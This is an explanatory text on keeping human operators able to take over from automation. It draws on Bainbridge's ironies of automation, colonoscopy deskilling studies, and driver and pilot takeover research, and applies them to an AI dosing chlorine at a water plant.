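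A second check helps when the response is expensive, such as closing the plant. Suppose a ten-minute hand test also catches 95% of dangerous doses and wrongly flags only 1% of safe ones. If the detector and the hand test err independently, a problem flagged by both has a 64% chance of being real, up from 1.9% with the detector alone. But in the overdose example, the test would take all ten minutes allowed for deciding.

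### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Once operators believe an alarm, they may have to run the process themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explains why this is harder than designers tend to assume. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the ones they could not automate, including emergencies. The automation then removes the everyday practice that would have prepared people for them.

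Physical skills fade without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of only watching a screen, an experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually take over when something is wrong with the process, so taking over demands more skill than normal operation.

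Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of staff would lack this experience.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge writes that operators in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has been leaving the dosing to an AI takes over without this knowledge. If the operator at the water plant needed an extra 15 minutes to catch up, the margin in the overdose example would shrink from 28 minutes to 13. If they needed an extra 30, the overdose would reach the customer before they could respond.

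People are also bad at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cites research that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. In a more recent example from hospitals, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a sepsis detection model whose poor performance had gone unnoticed in routine use. In an outside evaluation, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it only 63% of the time.

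An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If deposits gradually block the chlorine pipe, the dosing model may open the valve a little further each day. The outlet reading stays normal until the valve is fully open, and then the chlorine level falls with little warning. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Gradual decline, which engineers often consider a virtue, therefore helps only if people can see it. An alarm on the valve's position would reveal the blockage.

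She did not think that people should handle every emergency. Her advice depends on speed, and the examples here apply it to the water plant:

| Time to harm | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A pump command that could burst a main | Automatic |
| A few minutes | A chlorine overdose when the first customer is close to the plant | A drilled routine, with automatic help if there are too many steps |
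| Long enough to work out what is happening | A chlorine overdose with 2 kilometres of pipe | An operator who checks and then decides |

Bainbridge argues against building a process if it can fail too fast for people to respond, no reliable automatic response exists, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

### What happened to unaided colonoscopy

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tried to measure the loss of skill. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth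 that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after.

The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational and compared two periods, and something else may have changed between them. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost unchanged.

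Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned that factors other than AI might explain the result. Sánchez calls the result an early signal from one non-randomised study.

In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably takes over one part. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for proper trials. They add that if AI weakens doctors' unaided work, trials that compare the same doctors with and without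 AI may exaggerate its benefit.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

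| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although the doctors may have improved with experience over that time.

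The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss of skill might fade after the AI is gone. The Polish study is more relevant to contingency planning, because an AI that fails suddenly leaves the work to people who were relying on it the day before.

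AI may still be a good choice for colonoscopy despite a loss of this size. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If detection rises by 8.1 points when AI works and falls by 6.0 points when it is unavailable, patients benefit on average unless it is unavailable more than 57% of the time. Observational studies often find a smaller benefit or none, which would lower that threshold. The average also matters less at a water plant, where one badly handled failure could harm a whole town.

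### Drivers and pilots taking over

Drivers vary widely in how quickly they take over. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control of an automated car in non-urgent situations. The fastest took about 2 seconds and the slowest nearly 26. A car travels about 430 metres in 26 seconds at 60 kilometres per hour, the top speed of BMW's traffic-jam system.

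In an ordinary takeover, international rules for automated driving systems give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins an emergency stop by itself. This fallback for slow drivers is sensible, but it depends on the car detecting that it needs help. If the software misjudges the road without detecting a problem, the driver gets no request to take over, and noticing the failure may take longer than all the other steps combined.

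Taking the wheel is also easier than understanding the traffic, and research on pilots suggests that lack of practice harms the mental part of a takeover more than the physical part. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' handling of the controls was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with tasks such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising an instrument failure. Budzyń and his co-authors cite another aviation study, by Haslbeck and Hoermann, as evidence that too much automation weakens manual flying as well.

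If water operators are like these pilots, they will remember how to turn the valve but may have forgotten how much chlorine water from a muddy river needs. A drill that only measures how fast they reach the valve would not reveal this weakness.

### Practice, simulators and enough people

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose having doctors regularly work with the AI switched off, and recording their performance with and without it separately. They cite no trial showing that such practice preserves skill.

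The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that regular practice without AI preserves skill. After the centres introduced AI, they switched it on or off according to the date, and the doctors in the study still did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If the fall in detection was a real loss of skill, working without AI almost half the time did not prevent it. One possible reason is a lack of feedback, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day. Bainbridge thought people build useful knowledge of a process only by applying that knowledge and learning whether it worked. The water operators have an advantage because the outlet analyser soon shows whether they chose a good dose.

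Every operator also needs this practice. If the utility switches the AI off for one shift a month, and ten operators work in pairs, each operator practices only about once every five months. Half an hour of manual dosing in every shift would give each person far more practice and let the utility compare the operators' doses with the AI's.

According to Bainbridge, a primitive simulator is enough to teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, so she recommends training general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. She also found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions do not cover.

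Some evidence suggests that practice makes people take over faster. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found that drivers responded faster when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. This supports drills, but does not show how long the improvement lasts or whether it carries over to a different kind of failure.

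General lessons about AI are probably not enough training for operators. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Operators need practice catching actual mistakes, so a simulator should sometimes recommend a plausible but wrong dose.

**Staffing for simultaneous calls.** Suppose the supplier's twenty plants can telephone a specialist when the AI behaves strangely, and each plant needs one 1% of the time. If the calls are independent, the chance that a caller finds every specialist busy is roughly

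| Specialists on duty | Chance that all are busy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.08% |

Three specialists would be too few if a bad update caused an overdose at all twenty plants at once. Detecting the overdose and closing the valve take 10 of the 48 minutes before the first customer drinks the water, which leaves 38 for the calls. If each call lasts 10 minutes, each specialist can finish three, so three specialists could help only nine plants. The supplier would need seven to help all twenty. It would be cheaper to let each plant's operators close the valve first and telephone afterwards.
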